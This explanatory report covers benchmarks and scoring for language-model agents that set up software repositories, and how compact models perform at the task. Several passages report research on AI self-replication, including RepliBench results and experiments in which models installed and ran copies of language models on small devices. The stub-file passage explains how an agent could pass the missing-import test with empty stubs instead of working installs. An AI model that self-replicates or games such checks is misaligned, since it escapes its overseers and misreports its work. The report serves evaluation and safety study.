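# Automated repository setup by compact language models

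## What setting up an unfamiliar repository involves

Environment setup means preparing a machine to build, run and test the code in a repository. A repository is a project's folder of source code, configuration files and documentation, with a record of past changes, which developers usually share through a site such as GitHub. Code copied from such a site often does not run immediately because it depends on other people's packages, a particular version of its programming language and sometimes operating system libraries. Someone has to install these first. Researchers have recently tried using language models for this task, which can read a project's files and write the commands that install what it needs.

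Programmers regularly set up unfamiliar repositories by hand, and it goes wrong often enough to be a known problem. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of setup tasks from the software company JetBrains, cites a 2020 survey by Aghajani and colleagues in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue, and 63% reported inappropriate installation instructions. It also cites a study by Storks and colleagues (2023) in which people trying to reproduce language-processing research found setting up the repository the hardest part, and it could take several hours.

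### One setup, step by step

For a Python project that reads records from a PostgreSQL database and computes statistics on them, setup starts with reading the project's files. Most projects have a README, an introductory text file that may contain installation instructions, and one or more configuration files. In a Python project these might be `requirements.txt`, a plain list of packages, or `pyproject.toml`, a structured file that gives the project's name, the Python versions it supports and its dependencies. A dependency is a package or system library that the project needs to run. The configuration files also show which package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, the project's developers use. For instance, a file named `poetry.lock` indicates that they use Poetry. Of the 329 Python repositories in EnvBench, 270 use pip, the standard Python package manager, and 59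 use Poetry. The benchmark's Java and Kotlin projects use Gradle or Maven, which also compile the code. Where the README and the configuration files disagree, the configuration files are usually more reliable, because a mistake in them breaks the installation for the project's own developers too.

The next step is to choose the language version. A project may support Python 3.9 and later but fail on 3.8, or it may depend on something that a newer Python has removed. Tools such as pyenv install several versions of Python on one machine and switch between them. Many developers then create a virtual environment, a directory with its own Python interpreter and packages, so that the packages of different projects do not conflict. A virtual environment separates only the Python packages, while a container gives the project its own file system, including its own copy of the operating system's libraries,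 and shares only the core of the operating system with the host machine. Docker is the best-known program for running containers, and a text file called a Dockerfile lists the commands that build one. Studies of automated setup rely heavily on containers because a language model that issues installation commands can damage the machine it works on. Eliseeva and colleagues ran every attempt inside a container.

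Some of what the project needs lies outside Python. For example, psycopg2, the usual package for connecting Python to PostgreSQL, is partly written in C, and building it from source requires a C compiler and PostgreSQL's client library. These are system packages, which are installed on Ubuntu Linux with apt and cannot be installed with pip. A Python configuration file seldom lists them, so people tend to learn that one is missing only when a later command fails. System software can be hard to install even for someone who knows what is missing. All the automated approaches that Eliseeva and colleagues tried struggled to install the Android SDK, the toolkit for building Android apps, so the researchers added it to the container in advance.

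The package manager then downloads the Python packages from PyPI, Python's online package index. The difficulty is choosing versions. Each dependency comes with a version constraint, which states the acceptable versions, and each package has dependencies and constraints of its own. The package manager's resolver looks for versions that satisfy all the constraints at once. For example, if the project requires version 1.24 or later of numpy, a numerical library, and another of its packages requires a version below 2, the resolver can choose 1.26.4, the last release before 2.0. If a third package required 2.0 or later, no version of numpy would satisfy all three constraints, and the installation would stop with an error.

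These choices also depend on earlier ones. For example, PyPI has no prebuilt copy of numpy 1.26.4 for Python 3.13, which came out later. Anyone who chose Python 3.13 and needs that version of numpy must either compile it from source, along with installing any system packages that requires, or switch to an older Python. To spare others this search, some projects include a lock file, which records the exact version of every package the resolver chose. Installing from a lock file reproduces a setup that worked before, provided the Python version and operating system still match.

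The next step after installing the dependencies is installing the project itself. With pip, the command is `pip install .`, where the dot means the current folder. Many projects declare groups of optional dependencies, called extras, which pip installs only if the command names them. For example, `pip install .[all]` installs the project with an extra called "all". In a Java project, the equivalent step is compilation.

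The last step is to run the test suite, the small programs that a project's developers use to check their code. A test runner such as pytest first loads the test files, a step called test collection, and then runs the tests. Missing packages often show up during collection, because a test file that imports one cannot load. The cause of a failing test is harder to identify, because the code may contain a bug or, as with the database project here, the tests may need a running PostgreSQL server, which Python package managers do not start.

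Each setup command returns an exit code when it finishes, a number that is zero if the command reported no error. People who automate setup rely on these codes because they are the easiest way to detect problems, but they don't reveal every problem. For example, an installation command can return zero and still leave out a package that the code will import later.

Much of this sequence is mechanical, and a fixed script is enough for some repositories. Eliseeva and colleagues wrote one that looks for known configuration files, picks a Python version and runs the matching package manager. It fully set up 62 of 391 Python repositories, and a similar script for Java and Kotlin set up 309 of 977. They counted a Python repository as set up if the script finished with exit code zero and left no missing imports, meaning import statements whose package a static checker cannot find in the environment.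 Java and Kotlin projects had to compile. The researchers then removed the repositories the scripts had set up from their benchmark. Setting up the remaining ones takes some judgement, which is why language models are used for them.

### Three attempts at one repository

In the simplest approach, a no-feedback script, a language model receives a description of the repository and writes a complete setup script without running any commands. Eliseeva and colleagues, like others in the field, call this the zero-shot setting. The alternative is an agent, a language model that issues commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. Because the model only produces text, another program has to pass its commands to the machine and return the results. This program, called the scaffold, also supplies the prompt, tools, memory and limits. The language model inside it is called the backbone.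 The same backbone can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a success rate means little unless both are named.

The three scaffolds that Eliseeva and colleagues compared show how much the surrounding program decides:

- For the no-feedback script, a fixed procedure collects the directory listing, the README and the configuration files, and sends them to the model in a single request.
- The Bash Agent gives the model one tool, which runs a shell command in a container. The model has up to 30 turns. Each command may run for at most 360 seconds, and when its output exceeds 5,000 characters the scaffold cuts out the middle. The finished setup script consists of the commands that returned exit code zero.
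- The Installamatic agent, adapted from a system by Milliken and colleagues (2024), lets the model browse the repository for files relevant to installation and summarise them, after which the model writes the script in one go. The original version could test its result and try again. Eliseeva and colleagues switched that stage off.

They ran all three on tablib, a Python library for tabular data in many file formats, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the backbone each time. Tablib, an ordinary project, has no explicit installation instructions in its README and no separate installation script, so the setup details have to come from `pyproject.toml`. That file requires Python 3.9 or later and lists the packages for particular file formats as extras.

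The Bash Agent set up tablib correctly with few commands. It read `pyproject.toml`, found the version requirement and installed the project with the "all" extra, which covers every supported format. The no-feedback script also finished with an exit code of zero, but its setup was incomplete. It used Python 3.13.1, which tablib accepts, and it created a virtual environment and upgraded pip, though neither step was necessary. It installed the packages listed for testing but left out the optional dependencies, so parts of the library lacked packages that they import.

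The Installamatic agent failed to set up tablib. Its script selected Python 3.8.18, which is too old for tablib, and tried to install the dependencies through apt, the system package manager, instead of pip. The script stopped with exit code 100. Even without the apt mistake, the wrong Python version would have blocked the installation of tablib itself. A single configuration file contains the information needed to avoid both errors, and the agent was free to open it. Based on the whole benchmark, Eliseeva and colleagues suspect that Installamatic's prompts steer the model mostly towards prose documentation, which helps little when the documentation is thin. The tablib failure fits that explanation, though one repository cannot confirm it.

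Across all 329 Python repositories, with the same backbone and the missing-import test, the Bash Agent set up 18, the no-feedback script 15 and Installamatic 9. The order is the same as for tablib, but all three failed on the great majority of repositories, so the tablib example shouldn't be read as a measure of how far apart the scaffolds are. The no-feedback script also installed testing packages, which Eliseeva and colleagues count as unneeded. That is fair when success is measured with a static checker, but someone who wanted to run tablib's test suite would need those packages.

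### Compact models and the memory they need

A compact model is an open-weight model that fits on consumer hardware. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's servers. Here, the term "compact" covers models of up to about 14 billion parameters, with those of 30 to 32 billion as the upper edge. The most studied example for environment setup is Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has about 8 billion parameters. In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen3-8B for this task and describe the model as runnable on consumer hardware.

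Whether a model fits in memory depends mostly on its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 8 billion parameters occupy about 16 gigabytes. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes. This form of compression is called quantisation.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
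|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |

Consumer graphics cards mostly have between 8 and 24 gigabytes of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight needs one of the larger cards, but at 4 bits it fits on a modest one. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can fit on the largest cards. Quantisation rounds the model's weights, which changes its output and usually makes it somewhat worse. A success rate measured at 16 bits therefore may not hold for the 4-bit copy that a laptop can run.

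The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores intermediate results for each token in every layer. A typical design for an 8-billion-parameter model has 36 layers that each keep 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits, which takes 36 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.15 megabytes per token. Setup prompts are long because they contain directory listings and whole configuration files. Kovrigin and colleagues cut their prompts off at 30,000 tokens, and at that length the working memory comes to about 4.4 gigabytes, more than the 4-bit model itself. An agent needs more memory for every command output it keeps in its prompt.

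Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size is described by two parameter counts. Many of their layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model takes, since the next token may need any of the experts. The active parameter count, which includes only the parameters used to process one token, determines how much computation each token takes. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B has 26 billion total parameters and about 4 billion active ones, so it does roughly the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model but takes up about 13 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

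The AI company Anthropic experimented with running a language model on cheap Android television boxes, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reported in October 2026. Each box had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to spread the model over fifteen of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that rate, a setup script of 1,000 tokens would take more than 40 minutes to write, so a model that fits in memory can still be too slow to be useful.

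These calculations can't be done for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI has not disclosed its total or active parameter count. The "mini" in its name marks its place in a product line and doesn't establish how much memory it needs. Kovrigin and colleagues correctly list it among the closed-source models in their comparison. The tablib example is good evidence that the scaffold matters, but it doesn't show how a model running on a laptop would handle the same repository.

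### Who needs the answer

A compact model that could set up repositories would save developers hours, and their code would never have to leave their own machine. It would also help people who build training data and benchmarks for coding agents. These agents learn by running code and seeing what happens, so every repository must first work, and Kovrigin and colleagues describe this setup as the current bottleneck. SWE-bench, one of the leading benchmarks, covers only 12 Python repositories and still took substantial manual effort to assemble. Researchers who study AI risk ask whether a model outside a data centre could get software running on an unfamiliar machine, which is one of the things an AI system would have to do to copy itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for the wider ability with RepliBench, 20 evaluations of skills that self-replication would require, such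 as buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate below 5% for the best model of early 2023 and above 60% for two leading models by summer 2025.

Those RepliBench figures are more than a year old and describe leading models of any size. The tasks are also simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to get a copy running on a new machine and keep it there, which is the stage closest to environment setup. However, a model copying itself would be setting up software it knows on an unfamiliar machine, while a repository benchmark involves unfamiliar software on a known machine, often with a list of its installed tools.

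In Anthropic's experiments of October 2026, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, installed and started the software that runs a language model on eight of nine types of hardware, Tom's Hardware reported. The hardware ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre processors. No small model completed the whole replication sequence by itself. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, did so in four of five trials, but on emulated devices with deliberately weak security, and the model it installed was much smaller than itself. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The installation result is stronger evidence than that extrapolation, and it suggests that compact models may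 find installing software less of an obstacle than completing a long chain of steps.

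## How a setup attempt is tested and scored

A success rate for environment setup depends heavily on the test used. In EnvBench, 94% of the Python setup scripts written by the Bash Agent with GPT-4o finished with exit code zero, but only 6.69% also left no missing imports. Other researchers run the project's tests, compare the results with the developers' own logs, or try the commands in the README, and each choice changes which setups count as successes.

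The tests below are listed from most lenient to strictest, but the order can only be approximate because a test can be lenient in one respect and strict in another.

### Checks that don't run the project

The weakest test checks only whether the setup script returned exit code zero. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so a script that fails to install numpy on its third line and prints "done" on its last one returns zero. Adding `set -e` makes the script stop at the first failing command, but doesn't show that the commands were the right ones. The Bash Agent's 94% is also partly due to its scaffold, which builds the final script only from commands that have already returned zero. Even the fixed script by Eliseeva and colleagues returned zero on 235 of the 329 Python repositories, but set up none of them correctly.

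EnvBench's Python test also checks for missing imports with pyright, a static checker from Microsoft that reads code without running it. The check is fast and works on projects without tests, so it suits a benchmark of several hundred repositories. It is also demanding, because it covers the whole codebase, and the average Python repository in EnvBench has 779 files. One unresolved import in an example script or an optional plugin is enough to fail the setup. But because pyright doesn't run the code, a setup can pass with the wrong version of a package or with the project's database server not running.

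For Java and Kotlin, EnvBench tests whether the project compiles by running `gradle build` or `mvn compile`. A compiler has to find every class that the code refers to, with the right methods, so it catches many version mismatches that an import check misses. It can't catch a missing class that the program loads by name at runtime, as Java programs often do with database drivers. By default, `gradle build` also compiles and runs the tests, while `mvn compile` stops after the main source code, so the Gradle check may be stricter. However, Eliseeva and colleagues describe their check as compilation, which suggests that they switch Gradle's tests off.

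The Bash Agent with GPT-4o passed the compilation test on 196 of 665 Java repositories, or 29.47%. The 6.69% rate for Python comes from a different test, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that Java projects are easier to set up.

### Checks that run the project's tests

Test collection is the lightest check that executes any of the project's code. The test files import the project's modules, which import their dependencies, so a missing package anywhere in that chain causes an error. Collection doesn't detect a missing package if only an untested module needs it, or if a function imports it only when called.

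*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that writes Dockerfiles for Python repositories, along with a benchmark of 420 repositories. It counts a setup as successful if the Dockerfile builds and pytest can run the tests in the resulting container, whether the tests pass or fail. In practice, the agent may only collect the tests without running them. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the agent for its own comparison, reports that the original implementation stops after collection. *Repo2Run* attributes 24 of its 59 failures to timeouts while running tests, which suggests that the tests do run, although collection can also time out when test files import large libraries. The safest reading of its 86% success rate is as a rate of successful test collection.

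The benchmark for Installamatic, the agent by Milliken and colleagues, requires at least one test to pass. But a test of a small text-formatting function can pass while most of the project lacks its dependencies. Eliseeva and colleagues report that Installamatic in its original form set up 21 of 40 Python repositories by this criterion.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called AES-Bench, in which the test runner must start, run the whole test suite and print a final summary such as "5 passed, 2 failed". Import errors, compilation errors and crashes count against the setup, but tests that fail because the code returned a wrong value don't. An agent that installs everything but never runs the tests also fails. This standard is stricter about crashes than requiring one passing test, but more lenient about results, since no test has to pass. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each attempt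 by applying these rules to the record of what happened.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2024), who developed an agent called ExecutionAgent, check whether a project builds, whether its tests run, and how far the test results deviate from the project's own. They chose 50 repositories with available logs from continuous integration, a service that builds a project and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change. These logs record how many tests pass, fail and get skipped in a working environment, and Bouzenia and Pradel compare the agent's counts with them. The comparison is informative, but the evaluation is hard to scale because it needs projects with usable logs and, as Eliseeva and colleagues note, manual inspection for the other two measures. Matching counts also don't prove that the same tests passed.

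### Checks that use the software as intended

A test suite may not run the commands that users type, so *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also requires a repository's documented commands to work. It defines F as the repository's test suite and documented commands. An environment E is valid if it is a reproducible container image and, for every f in F, running f in E produces no failure caused by the setup. Failures caused by bugs in the project's code, faulty tests or unsupported features don't count against the environment.

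Under this definition, someone has to find the cause of each failure. Zhou and colleagues use a language model in two roles, "prosecutor" and "judge". The prosecutor reviews the record of the setup, checks that the core dependencies can be imported, tries a sample of the README's commands and runs the tests. It then lists any defects, with evidence for each. The judge runs one or two commands per alleged defect to confirm or reject it, and dismisses complaints about optional dependencies. A setup fails if the judge confirms even one defect or if time runs out.

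The procedure checks less than the definition requires. The prosecutor tries only some of the documented commands, and the judge considers only the defects the prosecutor alleges, so an attempt passes if the prosecutor misses its defects.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest test, which checks whether research software can run an experiment from the paper it accompanies. An agent receives the paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and may not use Docker. When the agent stops, a hidden script runs a shortened version of one experiment. The script for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks, trains on 64 examples for three steps. It also checks for a file that a central part of the method writes, so an environment that can only import the library would fail.

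Wang and colleagues had to write such a script by hand for every task, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 51 tasks. The advantage is that no language model takes part in the scoring. The results also show that agents judge their own work poorly. Across five models, 102 of the 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped on its own, often after a check that was weaker than the task required or that tested something else.

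### Hard cases

Pyright can fail to detect a missing package when Python code builds the package's name at runtime and then imports it, because there is no ordinary import statement to check. It can also report a working import as missing when a project adds a folder to Python's search path at startup. Running the tests avoids both errors, provided the tests execute the code involved.

Suppose one of a project's 200 tests fails because the project's code rounds a number wrongly. Requiring every test to pass would reject a correct setup. Pytest's exit code doesn't show whether the setup caused the failure, because the code is the same for any failing test. The setup passes under AES-Bench, and also under a comparison with the project's logs if the same test fails there.

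The database project from the first section is a harder case. If nobody has started PostgreSQL, the project's tests may fail to connect but still run to completion and print a normal summary, even though the environment isn't ready. A judge has to read the error messages to notice this. A comparison with the project's logs would show it immediately, because many tests that pass in those logs would fail in the setup attempt.

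Another mistake is to install packages for one copy of Python when the tests run under another. Each installation command still returns zero, and an import check detects the problem only if it uses the same copy as the tests. In a related case, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen Code, a general coding agent, set up a Python client for the TerminusDB database. The agent installed the client in a virtual environment, where pytest collected 1,499 tests and `pip check` found no conflicts between packages. But the container's search path didn't include the virtual environment, so typing `python` or `pytest` without the full path produced an error, and whether the setup works depends on which command the evaluator uses.

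Stub files create a loophole in the missing-import test. A stub file describes a module's functions and their types for static checkers but contains no working code. When pyright finds a stub but no installed package, it reports a different kind of problem, and EnvBench counts only missing imports. Pyright comes with stubs for some popular packages, including PyYAML, so code that uses PyYAML can pass without it. An agent could also write an empty stub for any package it failed to install. The loophole matters most when a model is trained against the test, because the training could favour stubs over working installations. Test collection closes the loophole by actually importing the packages.

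### Choosing the repositories

Eliseeva and colleagues began with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 commits, ten contributors, ten issues and ten stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. The projects also needed a permissive licence and a commit in 2024 or later. This gave them 2,590 Python repositories and 1,688 in Java or Kotlin. They then narrowed the list in three steps:

- They kept only repositories whose main folder had configuration files for exactly one of the usual package managers or build tools. This left 743 Python and 1,487 Java or Kotlin repositories, and it excluded collections of several projects in one repository, for which success is hard to define.
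- They removed repositories with Docker files, partly because running Docker inside their own containers is difficult and partly because a Dockerfile can give away the solution. That left 391 and 977.
- They removed the 62 Python and 309 Java or Kotlin repositories that their fixed scripts could set up, along with three that they couldn't process, which left 329 and 665.

The last step makes EnvBench harder than a random sample of similar projects. For Python, it removes exactly the repositories that a simple script could bring to zero missing imports, so the selection depends on the same check as the scoring. Any repository in which pyright reports an error that nobody can fix therefore stays in the benchmark.

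Hu and colleagues used almost the opposite criteria, choosing repositories from 2024 with more than 100 stars and a test folder. They collected 449 in December 2024 and kept the 420 with at least one unit test, without removing easy ones. The projects were at most a year old, so their dependencies had had little time to change. The date limit was meant to avoid projects that the models had seen in training. EnvBench has no such protection, and GPT-4o may have learned setup instructions for some of its repositories. That would raise EnvBench scores, so it can't explain why they are lower.

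Popularity also matters because well-known projects tend to have better documentation. Installamatic and AES-Bench include only repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Installamatic's repositories average about 19,000 stars, according to Eliseeva and colleagues, compared with 1,469 for the Python half of EnvBench.

A benchmark should also fix the exact version of each repository. Chen and colleagues criticise ExecutionAgent's benchmark for not doing so, because its results can change as the projects do. In the original evaluation, ExecutionAgent set up 33 of the 50 repositories. When Chen and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3 and their own test, it set up 18. The different model and test may explain the drop, but without fixed versions nobody can rule out that the repositories became harder to set up.

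### How 6.69% and 86% can both be right

The best approach in the EnvBench study succeeded on 6.69% of Python repositories, while Repo2Run succeeded on 86.0% of its own benchmark. Both used GPT-4o, so the language model doesn't explain the difference.

EnvBench excludes easy repositories, which explains part of the gap. If it had kept the 62 repositories that the fixed script handled, and the Bash Agent had set up all of them, the agent would have scored 84 of 391, or 21%. This is three times the published figure but still far below 86%.

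The tests account for more. A setup must satisfy every import in the repository to pass EnvBench, including those of optional features. It needs only the packages that the test files and the code they load require to pass Repo2Run's test. A setup that leaves out an optional plotting library can therefore fail the first test and pass the second. Both results are reasonable, because part of the project won't work but you can start running its tests.

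The score also depends on the scaffold. On the same 420 repositories and with the same test, GPT-4o reached only 9.0% in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for fixing bugs, and 22.1% when it wrote a Dockerfile from the README in one go, so the repositories are not easy for every approach. Repo2Run's agent has the advantage of working directly towards the benchmark's test, since it runs pytest during setup and continues until the tests run or time is up.

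When other researchers tried Repo2Run on different repositories and tests, its success rate fell. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 100 repositories from EnvBench with Alibaba's qwen3.5-plus as the backbone, and 45 passed their audit. Chen and colleagues changed it to execute the tests after collecting them and ran it on the 12 Python projects in AES-Bench. It set up 8 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3 with GPT-4o-mini. Twelve projects are too few for a precise rate, but these results suggest that Repo2Run's 86% success rate doesn't hold for harder projects and stricter tests.

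### What experts achieve on EnvBench

EnvBench includes a human baseline, which makes low scores easier to interpret. Two of its authors, both with professional Python experience, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 randomly chosen Python repositories. All 30 scripts finished with exit code zero, but only 20 left no missing imports, a pass rate of 66.7%.

Eliseeva and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Some repositories import obsolete modules, such as one that exists only for Python 2 in a project that otherwise uses Python 3. Others import packages dynamically in ways that pyright can't follow. Six of the ten failed repositories had only one or two missing imports left, while one had 248. Many of these environments may have been good enough for everyday work, but nobody ran the projects' tests to check.

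If the sample is representative, a perfect agent would score about 67% on the Python half of EnvBench, so 6.69% is about a tenth of what is achievable. But the sample has only 30 repositories, and the 95% confidence interval for that ceiling runs from roughly 49% to 81%. The agents' results on the sample are also odd. The Bash Agent with GPT-4o, which did best on the full benchmark, set up none of the 30 repositories, while the best automated approaches set up three. Still, no automated script left fewer missing imports than the expert's script in any of the 30.

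DeployBench avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues kept only tasks they could complete themselves, and their reference scripts pass on all 51. The benchmark therefore includes only research software that is known to work, so it doesn't represent research software in general.

### The gap between 90% and 38%

Zhou and colleagues used their audit to check whether setup tools are right when they report success. They ran several tools on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench, all with tests, using qwen3.5-plus as the backbone model. For three specialised tools, the success rate by the tool's own signal was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the rate under the audit. The gap was largest for the EnvBench agent, which succeeded on 90% of repositories by its own signal and 38% under the audit.

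The 90% that Zhou and colleagues report most likely means that the setup finished without reporting an error. They write that 90% of the repositories passed pyright's static analysis, which sounds like EnvBench's test for missing imports, but they also list the signals they compared as a successful Dockerfile build, an installation command that returned zero and the status code of the program that runs the tool. A figure of 90% is plausible for these signals, since 94% of the Bash Agent's scripts returned zero in the original study. It is hard to believe as a score on the missing-imports test, where the best published result was 6.69% for the full set of 329 repositories. Although qwen3.5-plus is a newer model than GPT-4o, 90% would also be well above the 66.7% that experts reached on repositories from the same pool.

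On that reading, the finding is still useful but less surprising. It shows that more than half of the setups that finished cleanly had a defect the audit could confirm, but not that more than half of the setups with no missing imports were broken.

The 38% is also much higher than 6.69%, although the audit covers more aspects of the environment. The newer backbone probably helped, and the 100 repositories aren't a random sample. Another likely reason is that missing optional dependencies count against a setup in the import check but not in the audit.

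The same model, qwen3.5-plus, set up the repositories and audited them. If it misses a certain kind of mistake during setup, it may miss the same mistake in the audit, which would make the pass rates too high. The pass rate stayed at 92% when Zhou and colleagues replaced qwen3.5-plus with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in their own agent, SetupX, which is some evidence against a strong bias. If the audit were more lenient on setups by its own model, the rate should have dropped, unless the stronger model's better work made up for it. SetupX has a separate advantage over the other tools because its scaffold includes a check that resembles the audit, and they were not designed around one. Zhou and colleagues don't report comparing the audit's verdicts with those of human experts on these 100 repositories.

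### Comparing an automated judge with people

Chen and colleagues compared AES-Bench's automated judge with human experts, who reviewed the records of 460 setup attempts and decided whether each had succeeded under the benchmark's rules. The judge agreed with the experts on 451 attempts, or 98.04%. It accepted 2 that the experts had rejected and rejected 7 that they had accepted. These mistakes had little effect on the overall success rate, which was 58.5% by the judge's verdicts and 59.6% by the experts'.

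This is good evidence that a language model can apply a clear rule to the log of a test run, but weaker evidence that the environments worked. The experts read the same records as the judge, so a record that omitted a problem could have misled both. All 460 attempts also came from a version of DeepSeek-V3, the model that served as judge, and another model might produce logs that are harder to interpret. The result also does not show that the audit by Zhou and colleagues is reliable, because the auditor's task is harder. Their auditor has to decide what to examine and whether the setup or the project caused a failure, while the judge in AES-Bench mostly has to recognise whether the tests ran to the end.

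### Partial success and repeated attempts

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a setup with one missing import from one with a hundred, so Eliseeva and colleagues also report the average number of missing imports. For the 44 Python repositories on which every approach produced a script that returned zero, the Bash Agent with GPT-4o left 52 missing imports on average, and the no-feedback script by GPT-4o-mini left 151. A few repositories can dominate such averages. In the expert sample, one repository accounted for 248 of the 295 missing imports. Including only scripts that returned zero also excludes many of the worst failures.

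Comparing the agent's result for each repository with the fixed script's avoids some of these problems. Among 228 repositories where both scripts returned zero, the Bash Agent with GPT-4o left fewer missing imports than the fixed script in 71, the same number in 119 and more in 38. The agent improved on the fixed script in many more repositories than the 22 it set up completely, but it did no better in the other 157 (69%), even though the fixed script uses no language model.

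The choice of threshold can also hide differences between agents. Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX and Qwen Code on 22 groups of related repositories, such as a client and the server it needs. Three people rated each result on a four-level scale. Each agent reached one of the top two levels, "full" or "mostly", in 17 of the 22 groups, but SetupX reached "full" in six groups and Qwen Code in one.

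Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. Pass@1 is the share of repositories it sets up in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it sets up in at least one of k attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, pass@5 would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice, attempts on the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so the increase is usually smaller. An agent that always sets up the same tenth of the repositories scores 10% no matter how often it tries. Pass@5 scores are therefore not comparable with pass@1 scores. To benefit from five attempts, a user also needs a way to tell which ones worked.

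### The main benchmarks

For each benchmark, the table gives the best score from the study that introduced it. The scores can't be used to rank the agents, because no two rows share both the same repositories and the same test. None of the backbones named in the table is a compact model.

| Benchmark | Size | Languages | Test | Best score (agent, backbone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, Python | 329 repositories | Python | Exit code zero and no missing imports | 6.69% (Bash Agent, GPT-4o) |
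| EnvBench, Java and Kotlin | 665 repositories | Java, Kotlin | Project compiles | 29.47% (Bash Agent, GPT-4o) |
| Repo2Run | 420 repositories | Python | Dockerfile builds and pytest can at least collect the tests | 86.0% (Repo2Run, GPT-4o) |
| Installamatic | 40 repositories | Python | At least one test passes | 52.5% (Installamatic) |
| AES-Bench | 112 repository versions | Nine | Tests run to completion | 75.0% (EnvPilot, DeepSeek-V3) |
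| ExecutionAgent | 50 repositories | Python, Java, C, C++, JavaScript | Project builds and tests run, with results compared to its own logs | 66% (ExecutionAgent) |
| SetupX | 100 repositories from EnvBench | Python | Audit of dependencies, tests and documented commands | 92% (SetupX, qwen3.5-plus) |
| DeployBench | 51 research projects | Eleven | Hidden script runs an experiment from the paper | 51.0% (OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex) |

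Wang and colleagues describe two further benchmarks that test skills these leave out. SetupBench, by Arora and colleagues (2025), starts the agent in a Linux sandbox and gives each task its own command for checking success, which allows a more specific test than a general import check and doesn't require a language model as judge. EnConda-Bench, by Kuang and colleagues (2026), inserts realistic mistakes into the READMEs of Python projects. It scores how well an agent plans, diagnoses errors and repairs them, as well as whether the project runs in the end, so its scores can separate an agent that never noticed the mistake from one that noticed it but couldn't fix it.

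## Success rates by model size

Untuned compact models rarely set up a difficult repository in one attempt. On the Python half of EnvBench, scripts written without feedback by Qwen3-8B set up an average of 2.6 of the 329 repositories (0.8%), compared with 25 (7.6%) for GPT-5. Both figures come from Kovrigin and colleagues, who ran six general-purpose models as baselines for the compact model they trained. Theirs is the cleanest comparison of model sizes because every model had the same repositories, prompt and test. Studies of agents cover fewer small models, and their scores are harder to compare because their scaffolds and tests differ so much.

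### Six models on the same task

Each model received the usual description of the repository and the Dockerfile of the container in which its script would run. The prompt also included a general-purpose setup script as an example, with instructions to write one more specific to the repository. If the example was the fixed script that Eliseeva and colleagues had used to filter out easy repositories, a model that copied it unchanged would have scored zero.

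Kovrigin and colleagues ran the EnvBench test five times per model. The table gives the average number of successes per run, the standard deviation between runs, and the number of repositories that each model set up in at least one of the five attempts. They also tested the models on the 420 Repo2Run repositories, where a script had to exit with code zero and test collection had to finish without errors.

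| Model | EnvBench, average per run | EnvBench, within five attempts | Repo2Run, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 ± 1.5 (0.8%) | 8 (2.4%) | 32 (7.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.6 ± 1.1 (1.7%) | 17 (5.2%) | 64 (15.2%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 ± 1.3 (4.9%) | 29 (8.8%) | 71 (16.9%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.6 ± 1.3 (2.9%) | 15 (4.6%) | 84 (20.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 19 ± 2 (5.8%) | 29 (8.8%) | 67 (16.0%) |
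| GPT-5 | 25 ± 3 (7.6%) | 43 (13.1%) | 106 (25.2%) |

Within the Qwen3 family, success on EnvBench rises with every increase in size. The average doubles between 8 and 14 billion parameters and nearly triples between 14 and 32 billion. The larger gain is harder to get on consumer hardware, since a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on most consumer graphics cards and a 32-billion-parameter one only on the largest. Qwen3-32B comes close to GPT-4o. Even GPT-5 falls far short of experts, who fully set up two thirds of a sample of these repositories.

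The same jump appears in a partial score, which is the average share of a repository's import problems that the script removed, counting a crashed script as zero. The average was 4.4% for Qwen3-8B, 10.0% for Qwen3-14B and 25.1% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4o and 32.7% for GPT-5. The two smaller models' failures on the strict test were therefore not just near misses.

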